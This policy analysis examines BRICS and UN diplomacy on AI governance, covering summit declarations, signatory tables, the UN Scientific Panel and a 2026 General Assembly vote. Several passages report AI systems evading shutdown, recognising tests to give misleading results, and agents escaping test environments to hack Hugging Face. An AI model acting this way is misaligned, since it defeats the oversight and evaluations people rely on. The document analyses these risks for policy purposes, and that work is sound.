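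The leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September 2026. According to Webindia123's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), they mentioned AI in many passages, including those on energy, banking, health, education and copyright. The table compares the Rio statement with the New Delhi passages as Webindia123 and Xinhua's Chinese summary describe them.

| Subject | Rio statement, July 2025 | New Delhi Declaration, September 2026 |
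|---|---|---|
| Benefits | A "milestone opportunity" for development | Immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development |
| Risks | "Immediate and long-term risks", with examples of misuse | A general call to mitigate potential risks |
| AGI | A paragraph of its own | No mention reported, but a commitment to implement the Rio statement |
| Loss of control, tests of dangerous abilities | No mention | No mention reported |
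| Human oversight | "Ultimate authority" for humans | Human-centred use of AI in education |
| Global governance | The UN at the centre | Praise for AI meetings in New Delhi and Shanghai |
| Open source | Encouraged, within national policies | No mention reported; better access to AI resources |
| Military AI | Excluded | No mention reported |
| Copyright | Fair payment to rights holders | Repeated, with a reference to AI training |
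| Energy | Less pollution and lower use of resources by AI | Energy-efficient AI, and AI to help manage power grids |

The AGI paragraph probably did not survive as a separate passage. Both accounts are condensed, so the absence of AGI from either is weak evidence on its own. But Webindia123's account is detailed enough to mention smart grids and a discussion paper on the green economy, and a warning about AGI would have been more newsworthy than either.

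Negotiators also had the Rio text to work from. In New Delhi the leaders recognised risks from the "misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge, heritage, and cultural values" that AI datasets represent poorly. That sentence nearly repeats one in the Rio statement. The negotiators could have carried over the sentences on AGI in the same way.

The AGI paragraph nevertheless remains BRICS policy, because the leaders committed themselves to implementing the whole Rio statement. It is hard to say what implementing the paragraph would involve, since the leaders set no deadline, defined no terms and gave no institution the job. In 2030, a government could plausibly claim either that it had implemented the paragraph or that the paragraph had not required it to do anything.

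Neither account reports any addition about the AI incidents of 2026, such as the agents that broke out of a test environment and prompted a debate about regulation in India. The call to mitigate potential risks repeats a phrase from the Rio statement, so it is not a response to those incidents. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped that near misses would change BRICS language quickly. However, much of the AI passage had taken shape by May, and a government that wanted to add to it would have had to start a new negotiation while the others were trying to save the declaration.

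The leaders congratulated India on its AI Impact Summit and acknowledged the contribution of China's Shanghai conference to international cooperation. The summary by Xinhua, China's state news agency, mentions the conference but not WAICO. Xinhua had a strong reason to report an endorsement of WAICO, so the leaders probably did not give one. Neither India nor the UAE is known to have joined WAICO, and either could have blocked an endorsement.

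The leaders' priorities were similar to those of other BRICS meetings that year. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhu, 2026) mentions AI only for its promise for growth. The BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) complained in a joint statement that a few countries and companies hold most AI capability, which deepens the digital divide. In October, members of BRICS parliaments backed fair access to AI for the Global South, according to IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026). Leaders, scientists and legislators can all agree on access because asking for it doesn't require any member to give anything up.

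### Where the members differ

In a July 2026 study for Fudan University, Jiang describes BRICS as a structure with several tiers, in which ministers' meetings support the leaders' summit and practical cooperation covers dozens of fields. Jiang also acknowledges that members diverge on AI in strategic aims, regulation, dependence on foreign technology, and sovereignty.

The members' different strategic aims show in their split between WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica. They also differ on regulation. A BRICS text that required binding tests would oblige India to change its voluntary approach, while one that rejected binding rules would offend Brazil and China.

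A member's dependence on foreign technology affects how much it can risk in a joint statement. If BRICS issued a declaration telling members to buy Chinese equipment, the UAE could lose access to American chips, whereas Russia has already lost that access.

AI sovereignty usually means a state's control over the AI, data and computing power on its territory, but BRICS members use the idea for different purposes. Russia wants to be free of Western standards, and Brazil wants to avoid depending on a few dominant companies, while Saudi Arabia has proposed letting foreign law apply in some of its data centres. They can all approve a declaration that mentions sovereignty because it does not define the term.

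A Chinese institute published the study, which recommends closer BRICS cooperation. The institute therefore had a reason to play down disagreements, which makes its admission of four more credible. The study is less reliable on disagreements that involve China, such as India's reluctance to follow Chinese leadership on technology. None of the four concerns catastrophic risk. This is consistent with the declarations, in which members have not discussed that risk in enough detail to show where they disagree.

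### Joint bodies and their work on safety

BRICS has no AI safety institute. It has several bodies and networks that deal with AI, but most exist to spread the technology.

| Body | Main work | Connection to safety |
|---|---|---|
| China–BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center, Shanghai | Cooperation on developing and using AI | No published tests of dangerous abilities known |
| AI Study Group of the BRICS Institute of Future Networks | Exchange of information and research | Xi Jinping gave it a role in preventing risks |
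| AI Alliance Network, started by Russia | Links national AI associations | Mainly joint research and business |
| BRICS Centre for Industrial Competencies | Helps manufacturers adopt digital technology, including AI | None specific to frontier models |
| BRICS Rapid Information Security Channel | Shares warnings of cyberattacks in finance | Could help against attacks by AI agents |

The China–BRICS centre is the best known. Xi announced it at the Kazan summit in October 2024 as a Chinese initiative to share the benefits of AI with the other members. China set it up and hosts it, so it is better evidence that China wants to cooperate than that the members jointly decided to fund something.

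The AI Study Group has the mandate closest to frontier safety. When Xi proposed it in Johannesburg in 2023, he spoke of fending off risks together and making AI more secure and controllable. But its parent institute is still incomplete. In New Delhi the leaders encouraged every member to nominate a national branch, which implies that some did not have one.

The information security channel might be more useful in an emergency. If an AI agent escaped from a developer and began attacking payment systems in South Africa, the central bank could warn its counterparts in Brazil and India before the agent reached them. Webindia123 reports that the leaders also stressed the importance of annual cyber exercises, which officials could use to practise for such an attack without negotiating a new agreement. But officials would only be limiting the damage, and could not make the developer test its next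 model.

A joint laboratory could do more, even without the cooperation of American companies. Scientists in India, Brazil and South Africa already have access to China's open-weight models and could test them for dangerous abilities in their own languages. But the members would have to pay for the laboratory without a common budget, and China would have to accept published criticism of its companies' products.

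### China's turn in the chair

China takes over the chair in January 2027 and will host the 19th summit. The other leaders promised full support for this at the New Delhi summit. China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026), published during that summit, presents closing the development gap and bridging the digital divide as two of BRICS's main tasks, so access to AI will probably be the priority again.

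China could also introduce stronger language on loss of control, using wording already in Xi's Shanghai speech and TC260's framework. It would give up little by proposing a general sentence, and the other members might well accept one, since India included the risk in its own guidelines.

A commitment to test frontier models for self-replication or resistance to shutdown before release would be much better evidence of concern. Among the members, the burden would fall almost entirely on Chinese developers. India, Brazil and the Gulf states would have little reason to block the commitment as long as it did not cut off their access to open models or require them to support WAICO. China would have to decide whether to accept a constraint that its American competitors had not.

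## Who attended and signed at the AI summits

No BRICS declaration is known to mention AI that escapes human control, but three BRICS members have signed an AI summit text that does. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from India, Indonesia and the UAE agreed that an advanced model might evade human oversight or copy itself without permission. Saudi Arabia also signed. Seoul was the second in a series of AI summits, after Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and before Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each summit ended with a non-binding declaration, so governments risked little by signing.

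### The signatories

The table covers the eleven countries on the official BRICS list and six others. Its sources are the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the copy of the Paris statement from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

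| Country | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Signed | No signature | Signed | Signed |
| Russia | Absent | No signature | No signature | Signed |
| India | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| China | Signed | No signature | Signed | Signed |
| South Africa | Absent | No signature | Signed | No signature |
| Egypt | Absent | No signature | No signature | Signed |
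| Ethiopia | Absent | No signature | No signature | Signed |
| Iran | Absent | No signature | No signature | Signed |
| UAE | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Indonesia | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Saudi Arabia | Signed | Signed | No signature | Signed |
| Kenya | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Nigeria | Signed | Signed | Signed | No signature |
| Rwanda | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
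| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Chile | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Mexico | Absent | Signed | Signed | Signed |

A signature normally means the government was invited and took part. A missing signature is harder to interpret, because the lists don't show who was invited or who came and declined to sign. Attendance at Bletchley is clearer because the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the confirmed governments, and none of the six countries marked absent is among them, although UKTN (2023), a trade publication, had expected South Africa to come.

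The Paris column is slightly less certain than the others. Canada's copy of the Paris statement lists 60 signatories (58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission). *France's AI Action Summit*, by the American think tank CSIS, counts 61, so Canada's copy may lack a late addition.

Six of the eleven countries on the BRICS list signed at Bletchley, four in Seoul, six in Paris and ten in New Delhi. The rise is partly due to wider invitations. Only 28 countries and the EU joined the Bletchley declaration when it came out, whereas India invited more than 100, according to the Canadian research funder IDRC.

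A lack of invitations is less likely to explain why China and Brazil did not sign the Seoul statement, since both had been at Bletchley six months earlier. China may have stayed out because ministers in Seoul accepted a role in promoting outside evaluations of risky frontier models developed in their own countries, which would have invited scrutiny of companies like Alibaba. Kenya had no such models, so it could agree without inviting such scrutiny. Brazil had no comparable reason not to sign.

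Surprisingly, South Africa and Nigeria did not sign the New Delhi text. It contains little that either government could object to, and both had signed the Paris statement a year earlier. Four other countries joined after the summit ended, so the missing signatures may reflect slow paperwork rather than refusal.

### Why Russia signed only in New Delhi

Russia's absence from the first three declarations probably has more to do with the hosts than with AI. Britain, South Korea and France had imposed sanctions on Russia over its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine signed all three texts. India had imposed no sanctions. The Kremlin planned to send a large delegation to New Delhi under Maxim Oreshkin, President Putin's economic aide, according to Daily Excelsior's *Top Putin aide to lead Russian delegation for AI Impact Summit* (2026).

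Russia might have refused to attend the earlier summits even if it had been invited. It signed the New Delhi declaration, but that text doesn't mention severe risks, so the signature doesn't show whether Russia would accept one that does.

### From catastrophic harm to "security aspects"

At Bletchley, governments including China, India and Brazil agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They attributed the danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that AI might do something other than what people want. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wanted developers of unusually powerful systems to test them for safety.

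The Seoul summit produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to a short declaration (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement, which is the one used in the table. It contains the most specific language on severe risk of any text in the summit series.

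The ministers said a model could pose a severe risk by giving real help to a terrorist group trying to make chemical or biological weapons, or by evading human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation". India, Kenya, Nigeria and Mexico therefore agreed that autonomous replication was dangerous. Guatemala went further sixteen months later, when it proposed a red line at the Security Council that would prohibit it.

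The same ministers planned to identify thresholds for severe risk. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains none. It commends the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and repeats the general aim of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. It names only one specific risk that governments promised to keep addressing, the risk to "information integrity", which covers problems such as fake videos.

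The New Delhi declaration does not contain even the general words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Governments agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and endorsed "industry-led voluntary measures" along with technical solutions and suitable policies.

Nine countries in the table signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi texts. They were probably willing to sign whatever the host had drafted as long as it required little of them, since it is unlikely that all nine stopped worrying about losing control of AI in under two years. Their Seoul signatures are therefore weak evidence that they are concerned about loss of control, but good evidence that explicit language about it does not keep them from signing.

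### What governments endorsed in New Delhi

India organised the summit around seven themes, which it called chakras. Each theme had at least one document, platform or network for governments to note or recognise.

| Theme | Main product | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | Copying successful uses of AI in other regions |
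| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Linking researchers and pooling their resources |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Wider use of AI in society |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Preparing workers and officials |
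| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | AI that uses less energy |

The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and every row of the table includes something labelled voluntary. India has taken a similar approach to AI safety at home.

The Trusted AI Commons is the product closest to frontier safety. A regulator in Dhaka could take a ready-made test from it instead of paying someone to write one. If governments added tests of whether a model deceives people or helps with weapons, officials in poorer countries could at least check open-weight models themselves, but the declaration does not call for such tests.

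Developing countries also helped design some of the products. Singapore, India and Canada co-chaired the working group behind the science network, according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Minister Josephine Teo’s Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

#### How many countries signed

Reports of the number of signatories differ because the list kept growing and because some counts treat organisations as countries.

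- On 21 February 2026, 86 countries and two organisations had signed, which makes 88. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.
- A copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, because it includes Bangladesh.
- By 24 February, Costa Rica and Guatemala had also joined, for a total of 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That was 89 countries and the two organisations.
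- The foreign ministry's longer list adds Colombia, which makes 90 countries and the two organisations.

#### Was the declaration too general?

The range of signatories suggests that the text required little of them. Russia and Ukraine both signed it while at war with each other, and so did Israel and Iran. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it, and reported that analysts had expected none from a summit with such a broad focus. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) reported that some experts doubted the summit or its declaration could change the course of international AI governance.

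Critics complain that a text this general protects nobody. If biased software refuses a Kenyan farmer a loan, the text gives the farmer no right to appeal. The text also would not help Kenya if an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in California, because no developer has promised to do anything differently.

India's organisers instead judged the summit by the number of signatories to its declaration. When the declaration was a day late, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was already "huge consensus" and "we are just trying to maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 signatures by then and wanted over 80. The state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) likewise presented the final number as proof of a global consensus.

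The New Delhi declaration is a partial answer to the critics, because it was the first in the summit series that the United States, China and Russia all signed, and any serious agreement on frontier AI would need at least the first two. But the organisers secured those signatures by leaving out everything the three might have disputed, so the declaration does not show whether they could agree on a duty.

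Countries could also sign without participating much. China endorsed the declaration, although an attendee describes the Chinese presence as "almost nonexistent" in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). The summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, which may explain the low turnout.

### Who moved the agenda away from severe risk

The declarations suggest that the summit agenda changed more in Paris than in New Delhi a year later, although the same article presents New Delhi as the decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. France, a rich country, hosted the Paris summit and widened the agenda to include jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. It also wanted investors, and announced more than €109 billion in commitments, according to CSIS. India co-chaired the Paris summit, so it had some influence on the change in agenda.

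In Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned of "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025), and the United States refused to sign the summit statement. Britain also refused, but it complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. A year later both signed in New Delhi, where governments had endorsed voluntary measures led by industry. India wanted as many signatories as possible, and the United States was probably the most valuable, so India had a reason to avoid wording that Washington might read as regulation.

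*India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) argues that India used the summit to recast AI governance around access and the inclusion of the Global South, and to strengthen its own supply-chain partnerships. Research ICT Africa describes the new focus as a challenge to the narrow agendas of the earlier summits.

France removed most of the language on frontier risk, American opposition to regulation made it harder to bring back, and India then built a summit around access. Developing countries had good reason to want a focus on access, but it did not depend on France's cuts or American opposition to regulation. Ministers in Seoul had already put capacity-building for poorer countries and a warning about self-replicating AI in the same document.

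### The International AI Safety Report

The technical work that began at Bletchley has lasted better than the language of the declarations. Britain commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI that Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, where governments resolved to support future editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full report followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the report.

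The International AI Safety Report summarises what is known about the abilities of general-purpose AI, the harms it could cause and how well safeguards work, but makes no policy recommendations. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they do not negotiate the text line by line as they would a declaration. Neither China nor the United States, for example, can therefore delete a paragraph on open-weight models or loss of control.

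About thirty countries nominated panel members for the first full report, including Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. China's nominee was Yi Zeng, who in 2023 had warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. India's was Balaraman Ravindran, who later chaired the committee behind the national AI guidelines. His work on the panel may help explain why those guidelines treat loss of control as a serious risk.

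Kenya and Nigeria nominated officials from their technology ministries. Such officials can learn a good deal from reading drafts on deception and biological weapons alongside specialists, and their ministries could not easily pay for the same research. Russia, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia and Iran had no nominee and had also been absent from Bletchley.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Joint testing began with a much smaller group than the declarations did. On the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies to discuss cooperation on safety testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) records that the same ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to cooperate on AI safety science. Singapore was the only Group of 77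 member among them, and no BRICS member took part in either agreement.

China, India and Brazil attended the Bletchley summit and accepted the warning about catastrophic harm, but they were outside the group that discussed how to test for it. Their exclusion makes it harder to say that developing countries neglected frontier safety while richer ones worked on it. The published texts don't show whether the three countries asked to join.

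The network of safety institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Kenya, Singapore, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States. No BRICS member joined, and few had an institute that could have. India announced its institute in January 2025, and China presented its association in February.

Singapore contributes laboratories and money to the network. In 2025 it led a joint exercise in which members tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Malay and Swahili. Kenya took part and brought knowledge of Swahili, which most other members lack. But Kenya has far fewer specialists than Britain or Singapore, so it widens the network's coverage but adds little capacity to test the newest models.

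In late 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They could still run the same tests.

Companies signed a separate pledge in Seoul, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government, the sixteen signatories, from the United States, China, the Middle East and elsewhere, agreed to set thresholds for unmanageable risk. They included China's Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's G42, which carried out that promise in its February 2025 safety framework.

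### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It wants to give particular attention to developing countries' participation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the government has put Fabiola Gianotti, former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

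The UAE will host the 2028 AI summit, according to Swissinfo. It has signed all four declarations so far, including the Seoul statement on models that evade human oversight. As host, it would have the first chance to restore that language.

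## United Nations votes on civilian AI governance

AI summit hosts choose whom to invite, but all 193 United Nations members can vote in the General Assembly. Between March 2024 and August 2025, the Assembly adopted three major resolutions on civilian AI, all without a vote. In November 2026, one of its committees split 79 to 57 over a Russian draft that supported two bodies the Assembly had created by consensus fifteen months earlier.

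### How a text passes, and why abstentions don't count

A government that wants a resolution circulates a draft, negotiates over it and looks for co-sponsors. If no delegation objects, the General Assembly adopts the text without a vote. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote instead.

Most General Assembly resolutions need a majority of the members "present and voting", which the Assembly's rules define as those voting yes or no, so abstentions don't count. In November 2026, the draft received 79 yes votes and 57 no votes, 136 in all, so it needed 69 to pass. The 79 yes votes were 58% of the votes that counted but 41% of the UN's members. If the 47 states that abstained had voted no, the draft would have failed by 79 to 104.

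Abstaining suits a government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to defeat it, or one that likes the text but not its sponsor. The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", such as recommendations on peace and security. The Russian draft would have needed 91 of the 136 votes to reach that majority.

Drafts on economic subjects start in the Second Committee, one of six main committees on which every UN member sits. The committee recommends texts to the full Assembly, which votes on them later, usually in December.

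### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024. Its strongest clause calls on states not to use AI systems that cannot run without breaking human rights law or that put people's rights at undue risk (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). China was among the 123 co-sponsors, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*.

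China's own resolution, on capacity-building, followed in July. It aimed to give all countries an equal chance to use AI and benefit from it. The United States let it pass without a vote, as China had done with the American text.

Neither resolution covers military AI or mentions loss of control. A government worried about loss of control could cite the American phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", much as a Brazilian regulator could interpret a law about fundamental rights to cover catastrophic harm.

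The two resolutions were adopted without recorded votes, so their adoption shows little about individual governments' positions. The lists of co-sponsors are slightly better evidence, because each government had to choose to be listed. But a small mission may be missing from a list only because nobody there was following the subject.

### What developing countries won and gave up in 2025

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 in August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 experts review the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments discuss policy with companies, researchers and campaigners. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

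Developing countries gained a place in a process from which no group of rich states can exclude them. This matters most to the 118 countries that had no part in any of the seven AI initiatives counted in *Governing AI for Humanity*. Developing countries also did fairly well in the appointments that followed. Members of the Group of 77 supplied 17 of the Panel's 40 experts, or 19 with China's two. One of the Panel's co-chairs, Maria Ressa, is from the Philippines, and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue with Estonia.

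Global South states got much less of what required funding. *Governing AI for Humanity* had also recommended a global fund for AI and a network for developing skills. Resolution 79/325 created neither, so it gave universities in countries such as Zambia no chips or training. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Iraq's delegate said the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the talks, but that nobody should take this for a compromise on its core priorities. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records these priorities as robust capacity-building and meaningful participation. The Group repeated them on the day of adoption, which suggests it had not won both.

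The European Union got more of what it wanted. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and a Dialogue that would include participants besides governments.

The Panel's mandate restricts both sides. Its reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any, so its scientists cannot recommend that rich countries share computing power or that a developer stop training a dangerous model.

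The United States did not force a vote on the AI resolution, although at the same meeting it forced one on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It openly opposed the Panel only when the Assembly appointed the members.

### The vote on the Panel's members

On 12 February 2026 the American delegate asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names the Secretary-General had proposed, which included two Americans. She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

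The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. The Ukrainian delegate accused him of close ties to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, recalled the Group's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair say in global AI governance, and regretted the call for a vote on such an important matter. Paraguay and Tunisia, both members of the Group, did not follow its position.

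Another 72 states recorded no vote. Counting them as opponents would be wrong, because small missions often have nobody free to attend and states that owe the UN too much in unpaid dues lose their vote. Still, the Panel's mandate rests on the recorded support of only about three fifths of the Assembly's members.

Every full BRICS member except Indonesia has a national on the Panel, as the table shows. Saudi Arabia has none.

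| Country | Panel member |
|---|---|
| Brazil | Teresa Ludermir |
| Russia | Andrei Neznamov |
| India | Balaraman Ravindran |
| China | Haitao Song, Jian Wang |
| South Africa | Vukosi Marivate |
| Egypt | Mennatallah El-Assady |
| Ethiopia | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse |
| Iran | Hoda Heidari |
| United Arab Emirates | Tuka Alhanai |

These ten people are a quarter of the Panel, but they are not a BRICS delegation. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the UN chose the members from more than 2,600 candidates and that they serve in their personal capacity until February 2029. Some have built their careers abroad. Heidari teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and El-Assady at ETH Zurich. Song is closer to his government's institutions. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial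 intelligence* (2026) describes him as a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who also works at an AI research institute in the city.

After the vote, China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to make sure developing countries were heard. The Panel studied loss of control, although neither country is reported to have asked it to.

### What the Panel found about loss of control

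On 1 July 2026, the Panel published its first findings in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which is far more direct about frontier risk than any BRICS declaration. The Panel wrote that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking". It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that some had already broken them. In laboratory tests, some systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

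They also warned that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and at producing misleading results. If a model refuses a thousand dangerous questions from an official in Pretoria but has recognised that it is being tested, the official learns little about how it behaves with real users.

The Panel expects a wider range of disasters to become possible because AI can do more than people can manage. Its examples include amateurs using AI to carry out cyberattacks or cause harm through biotechnology. In the United Nations (2026) announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the other co-chair, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Ressa said the risks extended "to our species".

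The same report supports much of what developing countries say about access. By the Panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The experts concluded that countries are divided by their capacity to influence how AI develops as well as by their access to it. This strengthens the case for capacity-building as a safety measure.

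The experts also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time they have it. Ravindran is one of the report's 40 authors, although the committee he chaired had advised India to gather evidence before making rules compulsory.

The report has authors from every region, including China, Russia and the United States, so a government would find it hard to dismiss as a Western view. But it claims only broad agreement, and no member has to endorse every sentence. It is not entirely independent confirmation of the International AI Safety Report, because Bengio also chairs that report and Ravindran served on its advisory panel. No government negotiated or approved the findings, so they are evidence about the danger rather than about what any state thinks of it.

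UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to act on the findings. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). In September the Panel published a brief on misaligned agents, which pursue something other than what people want. The brief covered the July incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

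### The Dialogue in Geneva

Governments heard the Panel's findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The UN expected more than 30 of the 40 experts to attend. Resolution 79/325 had already set the Dialogue's topics, which include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, gaps in capacity, human rights and open models. Loss of control fits under the first two topics, though the resolution does not mention it.

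The Dialogue ends with a summary that its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia, write themselves. Governments do not negotiate the text and are not bound by it, so a delegate who disagrees with a passage on runaway AI, or on free computing power for Africa, has no need to block it. This makes difficult subjects easier to raise, but the co-chairs could record a concern about loss of control without committing any government to it.

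Developing countries mainly asked the new bodies for capacity-building and a real say, repeating earlier demands by the Group of 77, China and Iran. To take part, a government in southern Africa has to pay for flights, hotels and several days of an official's time, and it may have only one or two officials who understand AI. Zambia complained in November that nobody had secured the resources for poor countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue.

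Interest in AI grew quickly after Geneva. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of 194 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five four years earlier, and more delegations mentioned AI than climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, summed up their message as a call for human-centred governance that is attentive to developing countries and prevents a new divide. Before the session opened, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

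### Russia's draft and the vote of November 2026

Russia then proposed that governments themselves review the first year. Its draft in the Second Committee would affirm the UN's central role in discussions of civilian AI and express support for the Panel and the Dialogue. It also covered technology transfer, digital sovereignty, the digital divide, and cultural and linguistic diversity. According to Kommersant, one of its 13 points required respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system.

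Dmitry Chumakov, the Russian diplomat who led the negotiations, said that other governments had accused Russia of starting a parallel process, quoting selectively from the Geneva co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported that Russia removed the most disputed passages and accepted proposals from several regional groups.

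That was not enough for a consensus. In late November the committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, while Russian media reported 42 alongside Chumakov's comments right after the vote. The difference did not affect the result. The reasons in the table come from EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

| State or group | Vote | Position |
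|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The draft creates no duplicate process |
| Mexico | For | States must respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue |
| Zambia | Abstained | Poor countries lack secured resources to take part in the second Dialogue |
| United States | Against | The draft favours particular technologies and approaches |
| European Union | Against | It departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN process on digital policy |
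| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted no. Britain said the vote itself proved the lack of consensus. Cuba defended developing countries' right to a meaningful role in creating AI and writing its rules.

None of these governments is reported to have argued about loss of control, and the Russian accounts of the draft do not mention it. A yes or no vote is therefore not evidence of whether a state takes frontier risk seriously.

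### Where the other BRICS members stood

The press accounts report Russia's vote but not those of the other BRICS members, including Brazil, India, South Africa, Indonesia, Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the Gulf states. Kommersant names Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-authors. Belarus is a BRICS partner, and no full member other than Russia is on the list.

That absence is surprising because BRICS leaders had already approved most of the draft's ideas in their Rio statement of July 2025, including a central role for the UN and concern about technology in the hands of a few. A government that agreed to that statement would have contradicted little in its own policy by co-authoring Russia's text sixteen months later. The most likely explanation is that co-authoring the resolution would have been much more visible in Washington than signing a BRICS declaration. At a summit,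 India or the UAE can sign a text with nine other members, but on this resolution its name would have appeared beside Russia, North Korea and three others.

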